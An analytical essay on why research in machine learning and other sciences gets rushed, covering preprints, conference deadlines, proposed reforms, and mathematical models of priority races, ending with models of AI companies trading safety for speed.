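Missing a conference deadline usually hurts authors more than submitting too early. Suppose a paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance now, and four more months of work would raise that to 30 per cent. If the authors submit now and, if rejected, send the improved version to the next conference, their chance of acceptance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44 per cent. If they wait and submit only the improved version, it is 30 per cent. Rejection does them little harm, since NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors ask,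 and they can soon resubmit to ICLR, whose deadline has recently fallen about a week after NeurIPS announces its decisions. Early submission mainly burdens reviewers, since a rejected paper has to be reviewed again.

### Claiming priority with a preprint

A team that does not want to wait eighteen weeks for credit can claim priority by posting a preprint on arXiv, which does only basic screening. NeurIPS allows this even though its reviewing is *double-blind*, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, but it asks reviewers not to look for the preprint.

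*Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people about why people post papers early. The interviewees worked on AI, on how people use computers, or on both. Seven were doctoral students, five were professors, and the others were a master's student, a postdoctoral researcher and a software engineer. Five of the 15 posted every paper they wrote, and two had never posted one.

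Thirteen of the fifteen people mentioned visibility. One said that a paper is easy to miss when it comes out with thousands of others at a conference, so posting it beforehand works as advertising. Nine described posting as a norm in their community, and one had picked it up from her supervisor without discussing it. Eleven complained that peer review was poor or too strict, and seven that it was slow. A preprint also lets employers read a job applicant's work while it is still under review.

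Several interviewees also posted preprints to avoid being scooped. A doctoral student recalled two very similar papers appearing on arXiv two days apart, and thought either team would have lost its claim to novelty by not posting. Another student said researchers could once spend a year on a good problem and make the work solid, but now had to look for "low-hanging fruit" and either do it fast or give it up.

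Ten of the fifteen interviewees worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers, and a professor with more than thirty years' experience said there was a lot of "garbage" on arXiv. So some of them relied on preprints to share their own work but distrusted the ones they read. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these motives is, and Zhou and colleagues did not examine whether papers posted early contain more mistakes.

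Preprints could either increase or reduce checking. Posting a paper secures its date, so the team can spend the next few months repeating experiments without worrying that a rival will publish first. But the team has to race to post, and the posted version only needs to be good enough to support the claim. If the team then moves straight on to its next project, it may never do the extra checks.

### Complaints from inside the field, 2017 to 2020

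In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, who studies natural language processing at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, attacked "Adversarial Generation of Natural Language", a preprint from a well-known Montreal laboratory. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) reported the argument. Goldberg accused the researchers of overselling and "flag-planting", or claiming a large area of research on the basis of a small result. Their method handled only short sequences drawn from small vocabularies. They had tested it partly on sentences produced by simple formal grammars, and some of these sentences were not grammatical English. Goldberg also wanted them to compare their work with earlier research and admit its limits.

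Goldberg cared about an unreviewed paper because readers take a famous laboratory's preprints seriously, so everyone who later worked on the topic would have to cite it, however weak it was. He did not object to preprints themselves, and compared them to patents, a reasonable system that some people abuse.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that posting on arXiv was much more efficient than traditional publication and that two research communities need time to learn each other's methods. François Chollet, a Google researcher, agreed that some people post half-finished papers to be first, and blamed poor incentives. Ehud Reiter, a specialist in computer-generated text, gave reason to doubt that peer review would solve the problem. In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (2017), he saw major problems in papers at the top reviewed venues too, though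 perhaps less drastic ones.

Other critics looked at what reviewers rewarded. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, complained that papers reported steadily better numbers but offered less and less insight, so that the literature was becoming a "giant leaderboard". Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, gave the fullest list of faults, describing four and including examples from their own papers.

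One fault was presenting speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". It never defined the term precisely enough to test the claim, and later papers repeated the explanation as fact. Authors also used mathematics for show. The paper that introduced Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, included a theorem that had little bearing on the method's main use, and the proof was wrong. Some authors chose misleading words, such as "dermatologist-level" for a program that did one narrow part of a dermatologist's job.

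The remaining fault, failing to identify what caused an improvement, has the most to do with time. A team may change five things about a system, get a better score, and credit all five. To find out which change mattered, it has to do an *ablation study*, removing the changes one at a time and running the system again. It also has to tune the older system, adjusting its settings as carefully as it did its own. Lipton and Steinhardt cited a study by Melis and colleagues, who tuned several language models equally and found that a design hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer ones.

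In 2018, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that results across machine learning had improved faster than the field's empirical rigour, and they gave examples where the lack of rigour had slowed progress. They blamed a culture that rewarded beating the previous best score, and asked authors to report how they had tuned each system, run ablation studies and include at least one negative result. One of them, Ali Rahimi, had compared machine learning to alchemy in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2017. Yann LeCun objected that engineers have often built useful things before anyone could explain them, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

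Readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts gave them a better argument for speed. They suggested that research might work like a common method of training neural networks, which takes many quick, noisy steps instead of fewer exact ones and usually reaches a good result sooner. The 2012 paper on the Toronto network combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of those techniques later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it. High standards might also keep out strange new ideas, and in economics they have led to reviews that take years.

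Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that these points had merit, but replied that most of what they wanted would take only "a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing". If so, the field was giving up a lot of reliability for very little speed. But they may have underestimated how much those days matter to an individual author. For somebody who finishes the main experiment on 13 May, a few extra days mean missing the NeurIPS deadline and waiting until late September to submit.

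In early 2020, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award and sat on the boards of NeurIPS and ICLR, published *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, which focused its criticism on deadlines. He wrote that his group faced one roughly every two months, and that students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. In the final rush nobody had time to check the work properly, and authors seldom fixed a paper after acceptance because they had moved on to the next. Researchers also resubmitted rejected papers to one conference after another until a lenient set of reviewers accepted them.

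Bengio had the impression that doctoral students were finishing with at least 50 per cent more papers than twenty or thirty years earlier. Some of that increase may come from larger teams, as Fanelli and Larivière found for science in general. Running the conferences also took more work. In VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020), an industry researcher said that reviewing and organising took up so much of her time that reading and coding felt like spare-time activities.

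Bengio proposed that authors submit to a fast journal whenever they were ready, and that conferences choose talks from the papers it had accepted, including some a year or two old. Authors could revise in several rounds, and an extra week of checking would delay a paper by about a week instead of four months. He argued that conferences no longer needed to hurry because arXiv had already replaced them as the way to spread results quickly.

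He did not explain how the journal would stay fast, and it would have needed the same overworked reviewers. Its main advantage over the existing system was that it would spread their work across the year and spare them from reviewing the same rejected paper three times. Later in 2020 he gave a talk on the subject, *Incentives for Researchers*, at a NeurIPS workshop that tried a format similar to registered reports.

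### What conferences and journals tried

NeurIPS first addressed reproducibility, which is whether other people can get the same result from the same method. In 2019 it introduced a checklist for authors, which is now compulsory, and a policy encouraging them to release their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Both measures make results easier to check, but someone still has to check them, and a paper with an unfair comparison will pass if its code reliably reproduces the result.

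Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched a reproducibility challenge at ICLR in 2018, which invited people to repeat published work and report their results. University courses used it for teaching. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the organisers raised the rewards for taking part, first with publication in a specialist journal, then with posters at NeurIPS, and in 2025 with a separate conference at Princeton. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, although NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment.

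The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, tried to restrict preprints. To keep reviewing anonymous, it barred authors submitting to its conferences from 2018 onward from posting a paper under their names from one month before the deadline until the decision. Zhou and colleagues cite two findings that give some reason for concern. In a survey, over a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for papers they had been assigned. In another study, less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors.

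The ACL rule created a second deadline for authors worried about rivals. To get a public date before review, a team had to post a month before the submission deadline, which left a month less to check its work. If it missed that date, it could not post for several months, while competitors at other conferences posted freely. ACL dropped the rule in early 2024. One doctoral student interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that people in his field used to wait for acceptance before posting but no longer did.

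ACL also tried to loosen the link between reviewing and conferences. Its Rolling Review, which started in 2021, collects papers several times a year. Authors receive reviews, can revise and resubmit, and send the reviewed paper to a conference when they are satisfied. A paper that misses one round can enter the next a couple of months later. But each conference still sets a last round it will accept papers from, and authors crowd into it, so much of the old deadline pressure remains.

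*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, has no submission deadlines. Its editors aim to decide on most papers within about two months. They ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and tell them not to reject a paper for lack of novelty. The novelty rule matters as much as the lack of deadlines, because a team that has been scooped can still publish a sound paper, no matter how much later it submits.

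The new reproducibility track at NeurIPS works much as Bengio suggested. TMLR must accept a paper first, and a conference committee then gives it only a light check for suitability. Most researchers still prefer to submit ordinary papers directly to a conference. Submitting to TMLR avoids the deadline, but the journal cannot make employers value its papers as highly as those from NeurIPS.

### Is the yearly cycle too slow?

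All these reforms are based on the assumption that authors need more time. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, a 2025 position paper by Chen, Duan and colleagues, argues that conferences already take too long. Nearly seven months pass between submission and presentation, and the paper cites studies suggesting that the abilities of AI agents double about every seven months. It concludes that research can be out of date by the time its authors present it, and that a rejected paper may no longer be novel enough for the next conference.

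AI systems can improve quickly without papers losing their value at the same rate. A record score may last a few weeks, while a proof or a careful account of why a method works can remain useful for decades. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the delay with any single figure. Most readers will have seen the preprint long before the talk, so the delay does more harm to authors who need an acceptance for a job application. It gives them a reason to choose projects that can survive several months of waiting or to submit before the work is ready.

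Chen and colleagues have firmer evidence on output. They divided the number of papers at leading AI conferences by the number of faculty members in the field, and found that the rate had more than doubled in a decade to over 4.5 papers per person a year. Larger research groups could explain part of the rise, because professors with more students appear on more papers. Chen and colleagues also analysed 405 Reddit discussions of conferences and classed over 71 per cent as negative, but contented researchers have less reason to start such a discussion.

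One proposal is to split the conference into parts. A single worldwide system would review papers all year round, and authors would present accepted work at regional meetings of 500 to 1,500 people, linked online. Year-round review would help authors who want a quick decision as well as those who want another month. It would do much less to reduce the number of papers, because researchers who can submit at any time and are still judged on output may submit more often.

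### A place to publish refutations

The case for fast publication assumes that other people will find the errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Stanford, argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that machine learning gives people little reason to do so. The large conferences have no standing editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and proving that a paper is seriously wrong often takes much longer. Critics can write a blog post or leave a public comment, but neither carries the authority of a reviewed paper.

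ICML named a 2022 paper on privacy as one of its outstanding papers, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues then showed that the paper's method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. In another case, the online journal Distill published a critique of a well-known paper, and the critique has received about 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticised.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review refutations in a separate track, judge them on rigour and importance, and link each one to the paper it criticises. The original authors would have a chance to respond. Rivals could use the track to settle scores, and refutations can be mistaken. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one team that reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers did not work, then found errors in its own experiments. They also concede that the main conferences have accepted and even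 honoured some critical papers, but say that reviewers are often indifferent to such work.

Schaeffer (2026) reports in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that a colleague spent three months trying to improve on min-p, a method for choosing each next word when a language model writes. ICLR had selected the min-p paper in 2025 for a talk, an honour given to about the top 1 per cent of submissions. The colleague found that he could make almost any such method look best by tuning it more than the others. Schaeffer's team then used about 6,000 hours of processor time to compare four methods on a set of mathematics problems, tuning each equally, and found that all four performed roughly the same.

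Schaeffer also says the paper claimed 54,000 software projects used min-p, a figure that came from a text search with many false matches. Three of the four reviewers had cited the figure in their favourable reviews. The min-p authors withdrew it and added some omitted data, but kept their main conclusions. Conferences rejected Schaeffer's critique more than once, and ICML referred it for an ethics review over its accusatory tone.

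This is one side's account of a dispute, and reviewers may have had good reasons to dislike the critique, but the equal-tuning experiment is substantial evidence against the original claim. The case is weaker evidence about the effects of haste. Schaeffer thinks five minutes of searching would have exposed the adoption figure, so the reviewers' failure to check it had more to do with attention and incentives than with a five-week limit.

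Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in NeurIPS's position paper track. The following year, NeurIPS opened a reproducibility track that partly meets the proposal by welcoming failed attempts to repeat a result. The track is less suited to critics who can repeat a result but dispute the conclusion drawn from it.

### Why single fixes fall short

Researchers in software engineering, a neighbouring field that also publishes through conferences, have similar complaints. In a survey of 280 of them, over 40 per cent named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress. Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, use the survey to argue that reforms fail because each one changes a single part of the system and the other parts counteract the change.

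One account describes the pressure as a loop. University rankings lead departments to reward papers at selective conferences, so researchers submit more. The conferences then reject more papers, which makes acceptance more prestigious, and authors resubmit the rejected ones. Reviewing all these submissions leaves hiring committees less time to read candidates' work, so they count papers instead, which gives researchers a reason to submit even more.

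In 2015 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, tried to reduce the pressure to publish many papers by recommending that employers judge candidates on three to five of them. Shaw and colleagues say this did not succeed on its own, because rankings, funders and conferences kept rewarding the number of papers. The same reasoning explains why researchers kept submitting to conferences after the journal TMLR did away with deadlines.

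One idea, from the computer scientist John Hopcroft, is to judge researchers on three papers drawn at random from their CVs. A hasty paper could then count against them, whereas candidates who choose their own best three can leave it out. If five of a researcher's twenty papers were hasty, there would be a 60 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. An employer could adopt this alone, but its candidates would still be applying to other employers that count every paper.

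Shaw and colleagues would prefer universities, funders and conferences to agree on a ranking of publication types, with careful syntheses of earlier research near the top and preprints near the bottom. Most conference papers might then need less rigorous review, and researchers would gain more from synthesizing existing results than from adding another small one. Their loop is plausible, but they did not measure the strength of its links, and a reform that requires all these institutions to act together may never start. Smaller measures have sometimes achieved narrow goals. Within a year, NeurIPS got many more authors to release their code, without any change in how universities hire.

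## Mathematical models of rushed work, 2013 to 2025

Shaw and colleagues described their loop in words, so it is hard to tell how much changing one part would alter what researchers do. Other writers have put parts of the argument into equations or computer simulations. These models can show what must be true for competition to shorten the work, though they cannot show how people actually behave. A few suggest that a sensible-sounding remedy would backfire.

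### How long to wait: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher with a promising result must decide how many months, m, to spend improving it before she publishes. After m months its quality is Q = 1 − e^(−0.1m), where e is about 2.718. Quality rises from 0 towards 1 at a slowing rate, reaching 0.39 after five months, 0.63 after ten and 0.86 after twenty. Each month of waiting brings a loss equal to 2 per cent of the work's value, because readers have to do without it and she could be working on something else.

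A rival on the same problem finishes at a rate of 10 per cent a month, so the chance that he has not finished by month m is e^(−0.1m). If she publishes first, she gets all the credit. If he does, she keeps a share, s. Her expected payoff is:

e^(−0.02m) × Q × [s + (1 − s)e^(−0.1m)]

The square bracket is the credit she can expect. She gets s whatever happens, and the rest only if the rival is still working.

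Without a rival, the bracket equals 1, and she should keep working as long as another month improves the work by a larger percentage than the delay reduces its value. If x = e^(−0.1m), quality is 1 − x and grows by 0.1x a month, a proportional rate of 0.1x/(1 − x). Setting this rate equal to the monthly loss from delay, 0.02, gives x = 1/6, so m = 10 × ln 6, or 17.9 months, and quality is 5/6, or 0.83.

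If the winner takes everything, s is 0 and the bracket becomes e^(−0.1m). Each month of waiting now lowers her chance of winning by 10 per cent, on top of the 2 per cent lost to delay. Setting 0.1x/(1 − x) equal to 0.12 gives x = 6/11. She publishes after 10 × ln(11/6), or 6.1 months, when quality is only 0.45.

If the loser keeps 80 per cent of the credit, the best time is 16.2 months, nearly as long as with no rival. Only a fifth of the credit depends on who finishes first, and by month 16 there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival has already finished, in which case hurrying gains her nothing. For these two reasons, waiting another month loses her about 0.5 per cent of her expected credit to the race, rather than 10 per cent.

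| Credit the loser keeps | Best time to publish | Quality | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 17.9 months | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 80 per cent | 16.2 months | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 50 per cent | 12.0 months | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| None | 6.1 months | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The last column measures the value of the work only by its quality and how late it arrives, regardless of who gets the credit. In this example, a winner-takes-all race destroys almost a third of that value, but the loss falls to about 6 per cent if the loser keeps half the credit.

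### Why the best projects may be the most rushed

The rival in that example finishes at a fixed rate whatever the researcher does. A real rival also decides when to publish, and might not join the race if the problem looks dull. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein included both decisions in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the full study behind the SIEPR brief of the same name. They extended the model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti with a first stage in which scientists decide how hard to try to enter the race.

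In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have the same idea for a project, and both can see its potential, P. Hill and Stein had structural biology in mind, where a protein has high potential if knowing its shape might help chemists design a drug. Each scientist decides how much to invest in getting started, for instance by writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a crystal of the protein. Investing more raises the chance of starting, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A scientist who gets started then chooses a maturation time. The project's quality, Q, depends only on that time, and the finished project is worth P × Q.

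Neither scientist can see whether the other has started. Each knows only that a rival is in the race with probability g, and that the rival may have begun up to Δ months earlier or later. Hill and Stein looked for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither scientist would want to change after learning the other's. With the winner's credit set at 1 and the loser's at s, Hill and Stein show that both scientists stop when:

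Q′/Q = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ × [2 − g(1 − s)])

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which quality is improving, and r is the proportion of value lost per month of delay. With no rival, g is 0 and the rule reduces to Q′/Q = r, which gave 17.9 months in the illustration. The remaining term is the extra loss from waiting in a race. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the loser gets less, and when the two probably started close together.

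The illustration's invented numbers show how much g matters. Suppose the winner takes everything and the rival may have started up to a year earlier or later. Both scientists would publish after 11.3 months if there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival exists, and after 6.8 months if they are certain of one.

The project's potential, P, does not appear in the formula. Higher potential increases the reward for winning and the loss from poor quality in the same proportion, so potential alone gives nobody a reason to hurry. It does affect the decision to enter, because both scientists invest more in a promising project. Each is then more likely to face a rival, so both publish sooner. Hill and Stein prove by contradiction that investment rises with potential. If a more promising project attracted less investment, a scientist working on it would be less likely to face a rival, could take longer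 and would expect a larger reward. But then scientists would want to invest more in it, which contradicts the assumption.

The model predicts that the problems scientists consider most important will attract the most competition and get the least careful work. Hill and Stein tested this prediction on protein structures.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The two scientists are identical and care only about credit, and the quality of their work depends only on how long they spend on it, not on skill or hired help. Because progress is secret, neither discovers that they are behind and gives up. Researchers also have to agree in advance on which projects are promising. Hill and Stein think this describes a field with a well-defined set of unsolved problems, such as the study of protein structures, better than one where people cannot tell what will matter.

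### When a rushed result is a waste

Hill and Stein also considered a planner who wanted valuable knowledge and did not care who produced it. The planner would follow the same rule as a scientist without rivals, Q′/Q = r, so every race in the model ends too early.

The planner would still want two scientists at the beginning. If each has a 50 per cent chance of starting, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will. But once one has started, the project is certain to succeed in this model, and the other scientist only creates pressure to hurry. The best arrangement would be to let scientists compete to start and then let the first one finish without competition.

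Structural biologists once had an informal rule roughly like this, according to a 2024 draft of Hill and Stein's paper. When a team announced it had crystallised a protein, others kept their "hands off" and let that team work out the structure. Growing the crystal was the risky part, so the rule ended the race at about the right point. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

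How much work a rushed paper wastes depends on whether other people can build on it. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. Hill and Stein point out that if he had feared a rival and published a year earlier with 350 species, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work. With a protein structure, the work has to be repeated. If a biologist publishes a blurred structure after six months instead of a sharp one after a year, anyone who wants the sharp version has to grow new crystals and spend the full year. The field then uses eighteen months of work where twelve would have been enough.

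This qualifies the argument that early disclosure lets others correct mistakes. Correction takes more work when a later team has to start again than when it can add to the first team's work. Hill and Stein do not say how much competition science should have, because their model leaves out other effects. For example, competition may make people work harder, and it may discourage them from collaborating.

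### Methods that spread because they produce papers

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist with no rival can take her time, but a real scientist without rivals may still need to publish more papers. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this pressure. It simulates the process Clancy described, in which haste spreads without anyone cheating or deciding to cut corners.

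The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort between 1 and 100. Laboratories that put in more effort begin studies less often, in about 63 per cent of time steps at effort 75 compared with every step at effort 1. One hypothesis in ten is true, and a study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time. A study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result 5 per cent of the time at effort 75 and 67 per cent at effort 1. Laboratories can publish all their positive findings but none of their negative ones.

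In 1,000 steps, a laboratory at effort 75 runs 625 studies and publishes about 78 papers, of which 36 per cent are wrong. A laboratory at effort 1 runs 1,000 studies and publishes 680 papers, of which 88 per cent are wrong. The low-effort laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers, partly because it works faster but mostly because it gets many more false positives.

After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at effort 75 and ran the simulation for a million steps. Effort declined steadily, and false findings came to dominate the literature.

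They then tested whether *replication*, repeating a published study to see if the result holds up, would stop the decline, on terms that strongly favoured it. Laboratories could always publish replications, for half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications.

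Smaldino and McElreath also compared careful and careless laboratories in a model without evolution. With enough replication, the careful ones did better on average, but a few careless laboratories escaped being checked by luck and had the highest scores. Since the most successful laboratories train the most successors, these few mattered more than the average. This is a reason to doubt that punishing errors will work in a field where a few star laboratories supply most new professors.

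The simulation contained an error that went unnoticed for years. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that a programmer rebuilt it from the written description without seeing the original code. Most of the results matched, but in one set of runs, where laboratories were supposed to evolve their own rate of replication, the original program had kept using the initial rate. When this was corrected, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies, because careless replications were at first an easy way to publish, and then collapsed. Effort still fell to its minimum, so the main conclusion still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have found the mistake.

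Evidence from outside the simulation fits the argument without proving it. Evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, the French national research centre, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013, although more co-authorship may explain part of the rise. Smaldino and McElreath also looked at *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Across 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, average power to detect a small effect was only 24 per cent and showed no sign of increasing, despite decades of advice from statisticians. Power may have stayed low for other reasons, such as the cost of recruiting more people for each study.

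### When careful work can survive

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careful work loses out because it does not contribute to a laboratory's success. Stewart and Plotkin (2020) changed that assumption in *The natural selection of good science* by having effort also go into reading earlier research and developing theory, which helps a laboratory choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. At the lowest effort, 1 per cent of its hypotheses are true. The figure is about 20 per cent at effort 5 and approaches 25 per cent as effort rises further.

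Careful methods could now survive, even without replication, because laboratories had to work for good hypotheses. A laboratory that cut its effort slightly would test more false hypotheses, reject most of them because it was still fairly strict, and so have less to publish. When every laboratory was given better hypotheses, with 25 per cent true regardless of effort, careless methods took over as before.

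Stewart and Plotkin's more hopeful result has two limits. Low effort is also stable, so a field that has already sunk to it will not recover by itself. Careful work also survives only where good methods can make false positives rare. With the numbers above and no replication, the best methods must produce false positives in no more than about 8 per cent of tests of false hypotheses. This requirement is looser if theory is better or if just 1 per cent of studies are replications. Replication thus helps a field maintain careful work, although it could not rescue the laboratories in the earlier simulation.

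The two simulations differ on whether careful work helps a laboratory publish, and the answer probably varies by field. A physicist with a strong theory can avoid wasting months on a hopeless experiment, but in a field with little theory, thinking harder may not improve a researcher's guesses much. Smaldino and McElreath accept that committees also consider the quality and importance of a scientist's work, and that this may be enough to protect standards in some disciplines.

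*The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) reviews this research and describes simulations of several remedies. Random audits of laboratories can keep careless methods from spreading, but only if auditors can measure a laboratory's rate of false positives accurately and scientists are willing to close their colleagues' laboratories. A combination of three changes also helps: journals publish more negative results, reviewers catch more false positives, and funders hold lotteries open only to laboratories with low error rates. Like the audits, the lotteries are difficult in practice because someone has to measure the error rates.

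Cailin O'Connor used a similar simulation to study ambitious projects. Risky methods could spread if successful laboratories could pass them on, because a few big successes strongly influenced the next generation. If a success was hard to repeat, students who copied the method usually failed, and safe methods spread instead. This is one reason young researchers might avoid ambitious work even after seeing it make their supervisor famous.

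### Small samples and the fear of being scooped

Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan combined an evolutionary model with a race for priority in *Competition for Priority Harms the Reliability of Science, but Reforms Can Help* (2021). Their simulated scientists differ mainly in how much data they collect before publishing. A larger sample gives a study more statistical power but takes longer, so a competitor is more likely to publish first. Successful scientists' sample sizes spread to the next generation.

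If a treatment shifts people's scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, an experiment with 64 people in each of two groups would detect it about 80 per cent of the time, and one with 20 in each group only about a third of the time. A laboratory that can test ten people a week would need about thirteen weeks for the larger experiment and four for the smaller. Scientists who would lose most of the credit to a faster rival therefore have a strong reason to choose the smaller one.

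Larger rewards for priority led the simulated population to evolve smaller samples and less reliable results, and more intense competition made this worse. *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019), by Tiokhin and Derex, reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. Volunteers who competed collected less information before guessing an answer and guessed less accurately. The experiment shows that people as well as simulated scientists respond to this incentive, although a game is very different from a career in science.

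Tiokhin and colleagues then simulated scoop protection by increasing the credit for a result that somebody else had already published. This made larger samples worthwhile, much as a larger s gives the researcher in the illustration more time.

More surprisingly, longer preparation for each study also helped. Suppose data collection takes one week for a small study and four for a large one, and preparing either takes a week. A scientist can finish five small studies in the time two large ones take. If preparation takes six weeks instead, a small study takes seven weeks and a large one ten, so small studies lose most of their advantage. Registered reports and other requirements to file a plan in advance have this effect, so the delays their critics complain about may do some good.

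By the same reasoning, Tiokhin and colleagues warn that faster journals could encourage poorer work, because they make it easier to publish many small studies. This is an argument against part of Bengio's proposal for a fast journal in machine learning. The warning and the proposal may not directly conflict, though, because the simulation does not include conference deadlines, Bengio's main concern.

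Rewarding negative results made research worse in the simulation. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, the first author's account of the project, explains that scientists received the same credit for a negative result however weak the study was. Small studies often miss real effects, so they became an easy way to earn that credit. The earlier finding that publishing more negative results helps came from a package of reforms that also included better reviewing and a funding test for error rates. Credit for negative results is probably useful only if someone first checks that the study could have found a positive one. Reviewers of a registered report can do this before the data are collected.

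One reviewer told Tiokhin and colleagues that their main findings were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair for the link between priority and small samples, because the team had assumed that large samples take longer and that latecomers lose credit. It is weaker for the results on start-up costs and negative findings, which few people would have guessed. None of the journals' reviewers checked the computer code, so the team hired an outside reviewer to check it.

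### Companies that trade safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that was published in a journal in 2016. They assumed that the first team to build a sufficiently powerful AI would win the whole contest. In their race one careless team could harm everybody, whereas a hasty scientist mostly damages her own paper and the work that relies on it.

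Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI is safe and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which every team gets nothing. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a measure of how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

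Suppose everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1, and the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could drop to 0.1 and win. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the runner-up would rather see a fairly careful leader win than win recklessly itself, so the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6.

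Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With μ set at 2 and enmity at 1, their model gives the following chances of disaster. The values of μ and enmity are arbitrary, so the percentages are useful only for comparison.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
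| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger here because the gap between the leader and its nearest rival tends to shrink, leaving less room for precautions. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, meaning that skill matters far more than skimping on safety, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. This is because the best of five teams is likely to be so capable that it can take full precautions and still win.

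In the model, knowledge raises the danger because teams that learn they are weak, or that the race is close, cut their precautions. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same moderate level of precaution. Taken literally, this is an argument against public rankings that show companies how close their rivals are. But the model leaves out outsiders, who can use the same information to decide which systems need testing.

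Later work changed several of these conclusions by changing the assumptions. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri let teams decide whether to compete. Because competing is expensive and losers recover nothing, only the strongest teams enter, and the number of racers is unlikely to become very large. But if teams can earn a smaller prize along the way, as companies do when they sell less advanced models, the race attracts more investment and public control becomes more urgent.

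Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack (2021) extended a model of this kind in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by letting companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profit. The promise makes winning less valuable, much as a larger share for the loser does in the scientist's case. They found that companies would often gain from joining such an agreement, especially when the race was more dangerous, and would rarely want to withdraw if they later learned one another's capabilities.

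In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues questioned whether racing is always harmful. In their model, teams develop a technology over many rounds, and in each round they can work safely or save time and risk a setback. If the race will be short, teams that ignore precautions tend to win, but private and public interests conflict only when the risk is in a middle range. When the risk is very high, teams take precautions for their own sake, and when it is very low, society is better off if they hurry. Under some conditions in long races, teams are more cautious than would be best for everyone, so a safety rule that applied in all cases could do harm.

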